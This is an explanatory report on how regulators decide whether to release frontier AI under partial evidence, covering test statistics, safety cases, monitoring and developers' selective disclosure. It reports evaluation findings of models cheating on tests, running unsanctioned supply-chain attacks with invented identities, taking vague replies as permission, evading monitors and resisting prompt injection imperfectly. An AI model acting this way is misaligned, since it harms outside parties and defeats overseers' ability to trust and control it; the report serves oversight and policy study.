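# How regulators should decide on AI deployment when safety evidence is partial and developers' interests diverge from the public's

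## What does a regulator decide when an AI system is about to be released?

Governments control many products by deciding who may sell them, to whom and on what terms. With artificial intelligence, they face this decision when a developer wants to release a new system that is ready or nearly ready. A deployment decision is a choice to allow, limit, delay, refuse or withdraw the release of a particular AI system to particular users. Most of the debate is about frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time, such as the ones behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude.

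Developers in the United States long decided more or less alone whether to release an AI system. That changed in 2026. Mondaq's *License To Model* reports that the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to cut off foreign nationals from a model called Fable 5. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* reports that officials vetted the first users of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 one customer at a time. A regulator has to act before anyone knows how safe the system is, and much of its evidence comes from a company that profits from release.

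### The available decisions

A regulator with full powers has six choices.

| Decision | Who may use the system | What can happen next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approve | Anyone the developer wants to serve | Penalties or suspension if harm follows |
| Approve with conditions | The same, as long as the developer meets stated terms (further tests, say, or reports of incidents) | Permission lapses or changes if the developer breaks the terms |
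| Limit access | Named customers, or a class of vetted users | Wider release as evidence comes in |
| Delay | Nobody outside the developer, until a date or a test result | Any of the other choices |
| Refuse | Nobody outside the developer | A new application, with new evidence or a changed system |
| Suspend after release | Nobody, or only some of the earlier users | Return to the market once the developer has repaired the fault |

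In practice the choices overlap. A staged release, for instance, begins as limited access for a small group of users, with a plan to widen it as evidence comes in.

The regulator's options differ most in how easily it can reverse them. It can widen a limited release quickly and easily. Suspension is also quick when the model runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can switch it off. Suspension does not work for an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the developer has published. Nobody can recall the copies, so approval is final whatever the regulator learns later.

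Refusing a release has limits, because the system still exists. Unlike a rejected drug, which mostly goes unused, a rejected model may still be in use inside the company that built it. Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Frontier AI Regulation* that thieves can steal a model before its release, and that developers use models internally and give them to paid testers well before the public sees them. They concluded that if models could do large-scale harm, a licence to deploy them might not be enough, and companies might also need a licence to develop them.

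### Review before release and enforcement after harm

The strictest kind of review before release is approval regulation, in which a company may not sell a product until a public authority has reviewed required tests and agreed. The usual model is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new medicines may go on sale. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, argue that the required tests and the power to refuse approval depend on each other, because the regulator bases its decision on the tests and uses its veto to dictate how companies test. The veto also leads companies to test more than they otherwise would, since the regulator's standard is probably higher than their own. A company with more products on the way also has reason to stay on good terms with the regulator.

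Many rules require reporting or approval, but not both. For example, a 2023 US executive order required developers of certain powerful models to report test results to the government but did not tie those results to any approval.

Under enforcement after harm, the developer decides whether to release the system, and the government or the courts step in when something goes wrong. Jay Clayton, who heads the AI task force that President Trump set up in October 2026, expressed this idea when he said of AI products that hack into websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." His task force is considering mandatory reports of such incidents, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*.

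The two approaches differ in timing and in the burden of proof, which determines who must produce the evidence and who loses if it is inconclusive. Approval regulation requires the developer to show that the product is safe enough, and keeps it off the market if the evidence is inconclusive. Under enforcement after harm, the victim or the government must show that the product did the damage, and the developer can keep selling it if they cannot. When the evidence about a system is partial, as it nearly always is for frontier models, the choice between these approaches can determine the outcome before anyone examines the system.

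A country can combine prior approval with other controls. The FDA approves drugs, and it also inspects factories, orders new warnings and takes products off the market. For AI, some form of prior approval has had support from inside and outside the industry. *Certified Safe* (2024) records that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, spoke in favour of licensing before the US Senate, and that Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed licences that would require testing before deployment and reporting of incidents. Carpenter and Ezell note that libertarian writers and organisations quickly opposed the idea.

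### Two ways to be wrong

An approval is wrong if the system's harms turn out to exceed its benefits, and a refusal is wrong if it blocks or delays a system whose benefits would have exceeded its harms. An approval can be right even if the system causes some harm, just as approving a drug can be right even if it has side effects. Because both errors are defined by outcomes, a regulator can weigh the evidence well and still make either one.

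A mistaken approval is easier to see than a mistaken refusal. Suppose a regulator approves a model and a criminal gang uses it to shut down a hospital's computers. Reporters can identify the patients affected and the date of the attack, and the regulator's signature is on the approval. Now suppose the regulator refuses a model that would have found the flaw in the hospital's software before the gang did. The gang still attacks, but nobody connects the attack with the refusal, because no one can observe what would have happened if the model had been released. The developer will complain, but it would also complain about a correct refusal, so the public learns very little from the complaint.

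Wrong approvals are usually easier to notice than wrong refusals, but there are exceptions. A wrong approval can go unnoticed for years if the harm is diffuse, slow or hard to trace. For example, people could gradually lose the habit of judging for themselves because they hand decisions to chatbots, without any single event that reveals the harm. A wrong refusal becomes visible when the same system is on sale in another country. People also notice what they have lost when the regulator suspends a system they already use, as Fable 5's users did.

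Still, the usual pattern gives a regulator who answers to the press and to legislators a reason to refuse too much. That incentive is separate from how the public ought to weigh a wrong approval against a wrong refusal. Waiting for better evidence does not avoid the problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science of AI risk, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may adopt useless or harmful measures, while those who wait for clear evidence may leave society exposed.

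### What the developer knows and what it wants

In an example with invented numbers, a developer has finished a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. Three more months of testing would cost the company $300 million in lost revenue and let a rival release first. The testing would also let its engineers repair a weakness, cutting the chance that criminals use the model for a major attack on hospitals from 2 percent to 1 percent. Such an attack would do $100 billion of damage, of which the developer would bear $5 billion in lawsuits and lost customers. The rest would fall on patients, hospitals and others who never bought the model and own no shares in the company.

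For the developer, the extra testing is worth 1 percent of $5 billion, or $50 million. It costs $300 million, so the company releases now. For society as a whole, the testing is worth 1 percent of $100 billion, or $1 billion. Even if the wait costs the developer's customers another $200 million, delay has a net benefit of $500 million. The company would gain from delay only if it had to bear more than $30 billion of the damage.

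In this example, nobody lies or miscalculates, and the developer and the public can agree on every number and still want different things. A regulator who knew the numbers could order the delay, but the 2 percent figure is in the developer's test records, if it is recorded at all. The developer knows more about the system than the regulator does, which is called information asymmetry. This asymmetry would matter much less if the developer bore all the damage itself, because the regulator could then leave the decision to the developer, who knows the most.

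Both halves of it exist outside the example. Developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up along the way and how the model did on internal tests, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that much of this remains undisclosed. Some of the secrecy has good reasons, such as protecting trade secrets and keeping models secure. Outsiders cannot easily reproduce the work either, when training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with banking, where US agencies employed over 60,000 examiners as of May 2022 and regulators see hundreds if not thousands of indicators for each bank every quarter. Nothing like that existed for frontier AI when they wrote. (The developer's knowledge is only greater, not complete. Anthropic has told investors that its models may notice when someone is testing them, which limits its own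 ability to judge their safety.)

The clearest statement of a developer's interests comes from Anthropic's draft prospectus for selling shares to the public. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that the company ties customer usage, and with it revenue, to new models, and calls a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases inherent to staying at the frontier. The company also describes the returns on its safety spending as unclear. A developer that holds a model back for more tests may lose customers to a less careful rival. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the later public filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow its releases unless the rest of the industry does too. Lawyers write the risk sections of such filings partly to protect the company from lawsuits, so a long list of dangers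 is poor evidence of how the company would act on any of them, and its account of where its money comes from is better.

The developer's interests and the public's coincide in places. A developer whose model causes a disaster loses trust, and its customers can leave. Anthropic's two largest customers brought in nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue and have no long-term contracts, according to L.A. Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). The developer may also have to withdraw or retrain the model "at significant expense", according to the public filing quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. The L.A. Times also reports that OpenAI held back a new model in late September 2026 after it did poorly in safety evaluations, and a cautious regulator might well have ordered the same.

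Developers fear regulation as well. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could lead to public backlash and sweeping new rules for Anthropic too, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. That gives the industry a reason to be careful, but the reason is weaker for each company, because the penalty for one developer's carelessness also falls on its rivals, however careful they are. All of these pressures work best on harms that are sudden, public and easy to trace to one model, and do little about harms that are slow and scattered.

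### Why AI is an awkward product to approve

According to Carpenter and Ezell, drug approval works because the regulator can tell what the product is, who makes it, how to measure its risks and whether the company ran the tests. Frontier AI does not meet these conditions well.

A regulator reviews a drug as a treatment for a particular disease, but the same AI model can draft letters, write software, answer medical questions and may be able to help with a cyberattack. A single decision on the model covers uses with very different risks, and refusing release blocks the harmless uses along with the risky ones. Because so many services run on the same few models, a single fault can also appear in hospitals, banks and schools at the same time.

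The product also changes after release. Customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data) or build it into software that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks, and either step can alter what it can do. At some point the result is a new product that needs its own review, but there is no settled rule for deciding when. These changes also make it harder to learn from accidents. Thousands of patients take the same drug, so liver damage in some of them is evidence about the risk to others, whereas an accident with a heavily modified model may provide little evidence about the original.

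The regulator also may not know everything the system can do. Engineers design a bridge to carry a chosen load, but AI developers train a model and then test it to find out what it can do. Anthropic concedes in its public filing that some capabilities may come to light only after deployment. Drug reviewers know to check for liver damage because they have decades of data on how medicines cause it. Nobody has a full list of what to look for in frontier models, let alone the probability of each item. Carpenter and Ezell think this may be the most important obstacle to an FDA for AI, though they do not call it permanent. Drug regulation itself took most of a century to develop.

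Finally, new versions arrive within months. Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after its chief executive published an essay calling on the industry to pace itself. Major legislation takes years, and rules can become outdated before lawmakers finish drafting them. For example, some governments decide which models need closer attention by the amount of computing power used to train them, but developers have since learned to get better results by using more computing power when the model answers. A year-long review like those for new drugs might end after the developer had already replaced the model. However, wrongly refusing a release does less harm when a safer successor is only a few months away, provided that the regulator can review the successor faster.

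## What can safety tests show before release, and what do they leave open?

A regulator that must review a model within weeks will rely mostly on test results. Some tests measure what the model can do, and others measure how well its safeguards hold or how it behaves when it works alone. Researchers also run trials with volunteers, and developers write arguments that combine the evidence. After release, monitoring shows how people use the model. Each kind of evidence needs different added assumptions to support a claim that a release is safe.

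### What the model can do

A capability test gives a model a task and records whether it succeeds. Testers cannot ask a model to build a biological weapon, so they set safer tasks that need some of the same skills. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues call these proxy tasks in *Safety Cases* (2024). One of their examples is opening an account on an online job marketplace without help, a small step towards a model that earns money and copies itself across the internet.

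When a model succeeds at a proxy task, the result is fairly easy to interpret, because the model has shown the skill. A failure supports a claim of safety only if four other conditions hold. Any model capable of the real harm must also be able to do the proxy task. The testers must have brought out everything the model could do, a process researchers call elicitation, and they must be about as good as criminals at thinking of ways to misuse it. The model must also not gain the skill after release, when customers train it further or connect it to new tools.

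Elicitation is difficult because the same model can fail with one prompt and succeed with another. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that measured capability also changes when testers raise the standard limit on how much computing power a model may use on a task. Testers can also train the model on examples of people doing the task and then try again. Clymer and colleagues regard this as the best available check, but it can miss a skill if there are too few examples or if the model can do the task in a way the examples don't show. A sufficiently advanced model might also hide what it can do. When testers fail to elicit a skill, they have shown only that they did not find it with their methods and budget.

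Developers can allow for this by showing a margin of safety. If a model cannot complete even the easy steps of a cyberattack, a better prompt probably will not make it dangerous. That margin has largely disappeared for hacking. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network without planting a way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, and a typical run cost $168.

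Even this success does not show that the model could break into a particular bank. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that no security staff responded to the attack, and that a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But a skilled person working with the model might get further than it did alone, so AISI describes the result as a minimum for what the models can do.

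Testers sometimes cannot agree on a model's score. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* defines as the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated, in one task by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

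METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours, and excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The estimates differ so much partly because METR has few long tasks. The Decoder notes that only five of the 228 tasks in the suite are meant to take 16 hours or more, so a few attempts can change the result substantially.

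Neither scoring rule is fully correct. A model that copies a hidden answer has not shown that it can do a 20-hour job, but its skill at finding flaws in the test software is a reason for concern. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

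A regulator could conclude from METR's work that Sol can probably handle software tasks that take a skilled person several hours, and that it cheats more than the public models METR had tested in the same way. The time horizon could not show that Sol was below a danger threshold of, say, 50 hours. Any reassurance on that point would have to come from the other evidence, some of which the developer supplied. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested for hacking skills also tried to cheat at least some of the time.

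### How much a clean record proves

Other tests count failures, such as dangerous answers or broken rules. Suppose that testers run n independent trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, at the usual 95 percent level, is the one that would produce a clean record only 5 percent of the time:

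(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the upper bound is

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1 percent. If people then use the model a billion times in similar ways, there could be up to a million failures. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the trials cannot show that. To lower the bound to one failure in a billion uses, testers would need three billion clean trials.

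Whether a million failures in a billion answers is too many depends on how much harm each one causes. A million rude answers might be tolerable, but a million sets of working instructions for an attack on a hospital would not be. For harms of that kind, no realistic number of trials without a failure is enough by itself.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If testers write 30 scenarios and run each one 100 times, they have 3,000 trials but only 30 different situations. In the worst case, every run of a scenario comes out the same way, so n is effectively 30 and the bound is about 10 percent.

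The bound holds only if real use resembles the tests. Testers might mostly try short conversations in English, while customers use other languages and let the model work for hours with access to their files. Clymer and colleagues also warn that some inputs that make a model fail badly are too rare to appear in testing but common enough to turn up among millions of users. Models can also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

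The mismatch can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, says its main tests of harmful requests use deliberately difficult cases and that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

The bound is least useful when users are looking for failures. Suppose one phrasing in 1,000 gets a model to give dangerous help. An ordinary user will probably never come across such a phrasing, but someone who tries 1,000 of them has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one that works (1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63). That person can then reuse and publish it, and the failure rate for everyone who copies it is close to 100 percent.

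In a 2025 contest, nearly 2,000 people attacked AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. According to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*, a single try produced a violation in 20 to 60 percent of cases, and after ten tries nearly every attack had succeeded. Newer models resist better, but a low failure rate per attempt gives little protection against someone who can keep trying.

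### How well the safeguards hold

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add separate programs, called classifiers, that block what the training misses. Skilled people or other AI models test these safeguards by trying to get past them. The most useful result is how much effort this takes. In the spring of 2026, AISI's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

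Safeguards that take six hours to break give strong protection if the developer spots the attacker in the first hour and closes the account, but very little if nobody is watching. A developer that claims its safeguards make the release safe has to assume that real attackers will give up sooner than the testers did, or that it will catch them first. Testers report the flaws they find to the company, which tries to fix them. Even if a fix works, the regulator still does not know how long the next flaw would take to find.

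OpenAI's newer tests account for persistent attackers. In one, an attacker gets a fixed number of attempts at GPT-6 Astra, and the model passes only if none of them produces unsafe help. Another hides malicious instructions in material the model reads while it works. Astra resisted 99.79 percent of these attacks, up from 96.23 percent. The improvement is large, but about one attack in 480 still succeeds, and a criminal can plant the same instruction on thousands of web pages.

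These results also apply only while the model stays on the developer's servers. Anyone who steals a copy of the model, or downloads an open-weight model, can run it without the classifiers. Developers of open-weight models can instead remove dangerous material from the training data. AISI studied this for models of proteins in October 2026 and found that it worked, but that further training might undo it.

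### How the model behaves when it works alone

A model may also do harm that no user asked for. Researchers test for this by putting the model in a situation where breaking the rules would help with its task, and counting how often it breaks them. AISI designed such a test after models attacked real targets during cyber evaluations, including one that AISI ran.

Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) ran 100 scenarios five times each in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*. In most of them, the model read a summary of earlier attempts at a difficult hacking exercise, all of which had failed. The instructions listed the computers it was allowed to attack. The model also seemed to have accidental internet access, but other AI models were simulating everything outside, so no attack could reach a real system. The team switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers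 to see what the model itself would do.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in 29.2 percent of runs, Astra tried to slip malicious code into public software that the target used. In these attempts, it invented identities and hid the code's purpose from the software's maintainers. The rate was 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5.

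The team then took the ten scenarios that had most often led to attacks and added one sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. The most serious attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. In the original version of these scenarios, Astra asked for permission in 82 percent of runs. An automatic reply always told it to use its best judgement, and it treated that reply as permission in 44 percent of runs.

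The result shows that Astra sometimes attacks outsiders when its permitted options run out, and that clearer instructions greatly reduce this behaviour but do not eliminate it. A regulator would have good reason to require secure test environments and monitoring, and perhaps an automatic reply of "no". But the 29.2 percent figure does not measure how often Astra would behave this way in ordinary work, because the researchers looked for scenarios likely to produce the behaviour. It also does not measure how often the released product would do so, since OpenAI's classifiers would probably have blocked much of it.

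The comparison with Sol is also uncertain. Astra more often remarked that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes gave this as a reason to go ahead. Souly and colleagues therefore cannot say how much of the increase comes from a greater willingness to break rules. By contrast, in OpenAI's own simulation of more than 54,000 of its coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misconduct as Sol. Both findings can be right, because ordinary coding work rarely leaves a model with no permitted way to finish. A regulator who saw only one finding would get the wrong idea about which model behaves better.

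Good behaviour in a test is also ambiguous. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI noticed and reported it, since more dangerous tendencies would then probably be discovered too. METR says it might worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. The argument makes sense, but it means no test result would settle the matter for a developer. METR thinks an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

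Tests of a model's conduct mostly detect behaviour that testers already know to look for. When the UK government presented AISI's first report on AI trends in December 2025, it said that no model in the tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. By August 2026, AISI had disclosed that agents in one of its own tests had acted against real people and organisations, behaviour it called new.

### Trials with people

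Human trials measure whether a model helps people do something dangerous, which a test of the model alone cannot show. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks, the volunteers worked without guidance on laboratory tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus.

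Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Because so few people succeeded, the trial could not measure the difference precisely. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, but the 95 percent interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

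The researchers had expected success rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In an analysis added afterwards, they combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, again with a wide interval (0.74 to 2.62). The AI group did get further through the intermediate steps of most tasks.

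The trial makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models tripled a novice's chances on a typical task of this kind, but it does not prove that AI gives novices no help. It also shows why written tests are a poor substitute for such trials. Leading models had outperformed experts on written biology tests, but volunteers in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

A regulator cannot tell from the trial how much the models of late 2026 would help, or how much a trained biologist would gain. The trial also did not include buying materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do. Even a larger trial would have some of these gaps. The results appeared six months after the volunteers finished, and by then developers had released newer models.

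### Safety cases

A regulator still has to combine these results into one judgement. Several industries use a safety case for this, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Clymer and colleagues divide the work into six steps:

1. The developer describes the whole system, including the people and software around the model, and where it will operate.
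2. It turns the general promise of "no catastrophe" into a list of outcomes that must not happen, such as the theft of the model.
3. It justifies its assumptions about the setting, for example that customers will obey the terms of service.
4. It divides the system into parts small enough to analyse.
5. It argues that each part is unlikely to cause one of the listed outcomes by itself.
6. It argues the same for the parts acting together.

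The aim is to show that the chance of a catastrophe during a stated period is below an agreed limit, such as 0.1 percent.

The paper describes four kinds of argument that an AI system is safe, and compares the system to a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control) or does not steal (trustworthiness). Someone might also accept the word of the head of the security service (deference), which for AI would mean relying on another AI system that has earned trust. As models become more capable, developers can no longer argue inability. OpenAI says Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems, so a safety case for Astra would have to rely on controls or on evidence that the model behaves well.

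A safety case states its assumptions, so a reviewer can ask how likely each one is to be true. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) proposes checking first whether the conclusion follows from the claims, and then how probable the basic claims are. If an argument needs ten independent claims to be true and each is 95 percent likely, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60 percent. If any of them is false, the argument no longer rules out a disaster, though one won't necessarily follow.

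Backup arguments help if they can fail separately. Two independent arguments that each have a 10 percent chance of being wrong will both be wrong only 1 percent of the time. If both rely on the same test method, the figure could be as high as 10 percent. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a sample safety case and lists as one possible weakness that two of the claims depend on the same kind of proxy test.

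The main objection to safety cases is that a developer that wants to release a model decides which dangers to discuss and which evidence to present. A reviewer who checks every step of the argument may still miss a danger that the document never mentions. Clymer and colleagues trace this criticism to the safety engineer Nancy Leveson and to Charles Haddon-Cave, who investigated the crash of a British military aircraft. Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", which would focus on how the system could fail.

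Clymer and colleagues propose that outside experts write a risk case to set against the developer's safety case, and that the regulator hear both sides much as a court does. They also want regulators to fund the experts, so that at least as much work goes into the criticism as into the defence. This answers the objection well, although the experts can only criticise what they can find out.

Outside review has already proved useful. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that its models could not scheme, or secretly work against their developer. The reviewers found important gaps, which they attributed more to the state of the field than to the company. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins (2026) proposes rebuilding AI safety cases on methods from industries such as aerospace and nuclear power. Those methods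 would make the arguments easier to check, but those industries also have decades of accident records to use as evidence, which AI lacks.

### Monitoring after release

Monitoring measures what happens in real use, so it doesn't rely on the assumption that tests resembled that use. OpenAI, for example, automatically checks for misconduct whenever Astra uses tools on a customer's behalf. Clymer and colleagues also want independent auditors to monitor released systems, and regulators to withdraw approval when new evidence undermines the safety case.

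Monitoring can keep people safe only if the harm is visible in the developer's records and someone recognises it in time to act. Neither is certain. A request for help with a program may look the same whether it comes from a security engineer or a criminal. In OpenAI's tests, Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to try.

Rare harms are also hard to pick out among so many harmless uses. Suppose 1,000 of a billion uses are dangerous, and a monitor catches 99 percent of them while wrongly flagging 0.1 percent of the rest. It will raise about a million false alarms and 990 real ones, so only about one alarm in 1,000 will be real. The company can check only a fraction of these alarms by hand. It could reduce their number by making the monitor less sensitive, but the monitor would then miss more of the dangerous uses.

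Monitoring a model after release works best for failures that are frequent and do little damage each time, because the developer can repair the model after the first few. It is much less useful when the first failure could be catastrophic. With an open-weight model, the developer cannot see how people use their copies.

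## How do a developer's interests shape the evidence a regulator receives?

A developer can mislead a regulator without falsifying any results. Many of its choices about testing and reporting could reasonably go either way, and a company that loses money with every week of delay will tend to pick the option that favours release.

### The developer's choices

The developer decides which tests to run. It can leave out tests for a danger it would rather not measure, or put so little effort into elicitation that a model's dangerous skill never appears. Outsiders would struggle to call a small elicitation effort dishonest, since there is no agreed standard for how much is enough.

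The developer also decides when to stop testing. Suppose a regulator wants evidence that a model fails less than 1 percent of the time, and accepts 300 trials without a failure as sufficient. A model that fails exactly 1 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of passing. If the developer runs ten batches of 300 and submits the best one, the chance rises to nearly 40 percent. A drug company could hardly afford to repeat a large trial ten times, but an AI developer can rerun an automated test overnight. Engineers may have good reasons to test again, such as having repaired a fault. But if they keep adjusting the model until it passes one test, passing it is weaker evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

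The developer then chooses which results to report and how much access to give outsiders. AISI's test of unsanctioned attacks required access to GPT-6 Astra with its classifiers off, and METR relied partly on OpenAI's own scores to judge GPT-5.6 Sol. An evaluator given a week with the finished product will find less than one given two months and access to the company's internal records.

Developers have mostly set their own thresholds for what counts as dangerous, in policies they can rewrite. After release, the developer is usually the first to learn of an incident and decides when to tell the authorities. If it waits three months, the regulator may approve another model with the same fault in the meantime.

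A legal duty to report helps only if someone enforces it. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, cite a finding that only about 41 percent of the clinical trials that owed results to the FDA in 2018 and 2019 met the one-year deadline. They also note that Merck delayed releasing data that linked its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems. The data came from trials after approval, when Merck was already selling the drug.

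### What silence tells a regulator

According to a well-known economic argument, hiding results should not work, because the regulator can treat silence as bad news. Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, made this argument about sellers who can conceal facts about a product but cannot lie about them.

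Suppose four developers have run the same safety test and scored 90, 70, 50 and 30. If all of them stay silent, the regulator can only assume the average, which is 60. The developers with 90 and 70 therefore gain by publishing. Once they have published, the regulator knows that a silent developer scored 50 or 30 and assumes 40, so the developer with 50 publishes too. Only the developer with 30 stays silent, and the regulator can then infer its score. Economists call this unravelling.

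The argument holds only if the regulator knows that every developer has a score. Suppose there are four more developers that never ran the test, and their models would also average 60. The regulator cannot tell them apart from developers that are withholding their scores. If the developers with scores of 50 and 30 stay silent, the six silent developers would average about 53, so the developer with 50 does better by not disclosing its score.

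Milgrom acknowledged that his model assumes the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* shows that unravelling fails when the receiver is unsure what the sender knows. A regulator of frontier AI is usually in that position, because it has no list of the tests the company ran.

Unravelling can also fail because the regulator is short of time. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the most favourable ones. The buyer expects this and assumes that the remaining facts are no better than the worst one reported, but does not learn how much worse they are. A regulator with three weeks to read a developer's file has the same difficulty, even if every page is accurate.

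People are also less suspicious of missing information than the theory assumes. In laboratory experiments by the economists Jin, Luca and Martin, receivers were not sceptical enough when senders withheld information, so senders did not always disclose what they knew. When the researchers told participants after each round what the sender had withheld, behaviour slowly moved towards full disclosure. A regulator rarely gets such feedback, and may never find out about a test that a company ran and kept to itself.

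### When the developer designs the test

A developer that designs the safety test has a large advantage even if it must disclose the full results. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed this in *Bayesian Persuasion* with the example of a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a defendant and must report the full outcome to a judge. The judge knows that 30 percent of defendants are guilty, and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. By choosing the right investigation, the prosecutor can get 60 percent of defendants convicted, even though the judge knows how the investigation was designed.

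The same reasoning applies to a regulator. Suppose that 60 percent of AI systems are safe enough to release, and that the regulator approves a system when it is at least 80 percent confident that the system is safe enough. Without a test, the regulator would refuse every system, because it would be only 60 percent confident in each. The developer does not yet know whether its system is safe, and wants the best chance of approval.

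It should design a test that every safe system passes, along with as many unsafe ones as the regulator will tolerate. If a fraction q of unsafe systems pass, the probability that a system is safe after it passes is

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4q)

Setting this equal to 0.8 gives q = 0.375, so the developer's best test passes all the safe systems and 37.5 percent of the unsafe ones. Out of every 100 systems, the regulator approves 75, of which 60 are safe and 15 are unsafe. As the regulator expects, a fifth of its approvals are wrong.

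An 80 percent bar makes sense if a wrong approval does four times as much harm as a right approval does good. If each right approval counts as a gain of 1 and each wrong approval as a loss of 4, the 60 safe systems bring a gain of 60 and the 15 unsafe ones a loss of 60. The test therefore leaves the public no better off than if the regulator had refused all 100.

| Test and rule | Safe systems approved | Unsafe systems approved | Net gain |
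| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No test | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Developer's test, approval at 80% confidence | 60 | 15 | 0 |
| Developer's test, approval at 95% confidence | 60 | about 3 | about 47 |
| Regulator's test, wrong 5% of the time in each direction | 57 | 2 | 49 |
| Perfect test | 60 | 0 | 60 |

If the regulator designs the test, it can aim to catch unsafe systems. With a perfect test, it would approve 60 systems, all of them safe. A realistic test would lead it to approve some unsafe systems and reject some safe ones, but a test with a 5 percent error rate would still provide most of the benefit. The regulator needs people who know how to build such a test, and many of them now work for developers.

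A regulator without that expertise can announce a higher bar. If it insists on 95 percent confidence, the developer has to design a much stricter test to get anything approved. But this rule is hard to keep. When a developer submits a system that is 85 percent likely to be safe, approving it is better than refusing it, so a regulator that decides case by case will be tempted to approve it. Developers that expect this will keep submitting weak tests. A bar set in law would be harder to abandon, but also harder to correct if it turned out to be wrong.

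The model overstates the developer's control over the test, because no company could tune a test to let through exactly 37.5 percent of unsafe systems. But it is too optimistic about what the regulator learns, since it assumes that the developer reports the full result and that the regulator understands how the test works. A real developer can choose a low elicitation budget, which lets unsafe systems pass, without the regulator noticing how weak the test is.

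Dai and colleagues relax the assumption about reporting. Their sender announces one test in public but can also run more in private and reveal only the good results. If the regulator can only approve or refuse, the private tests make no difference in the example above, because a system that passes the public test already gets approval. They matter once the regulator can also grant limited access.

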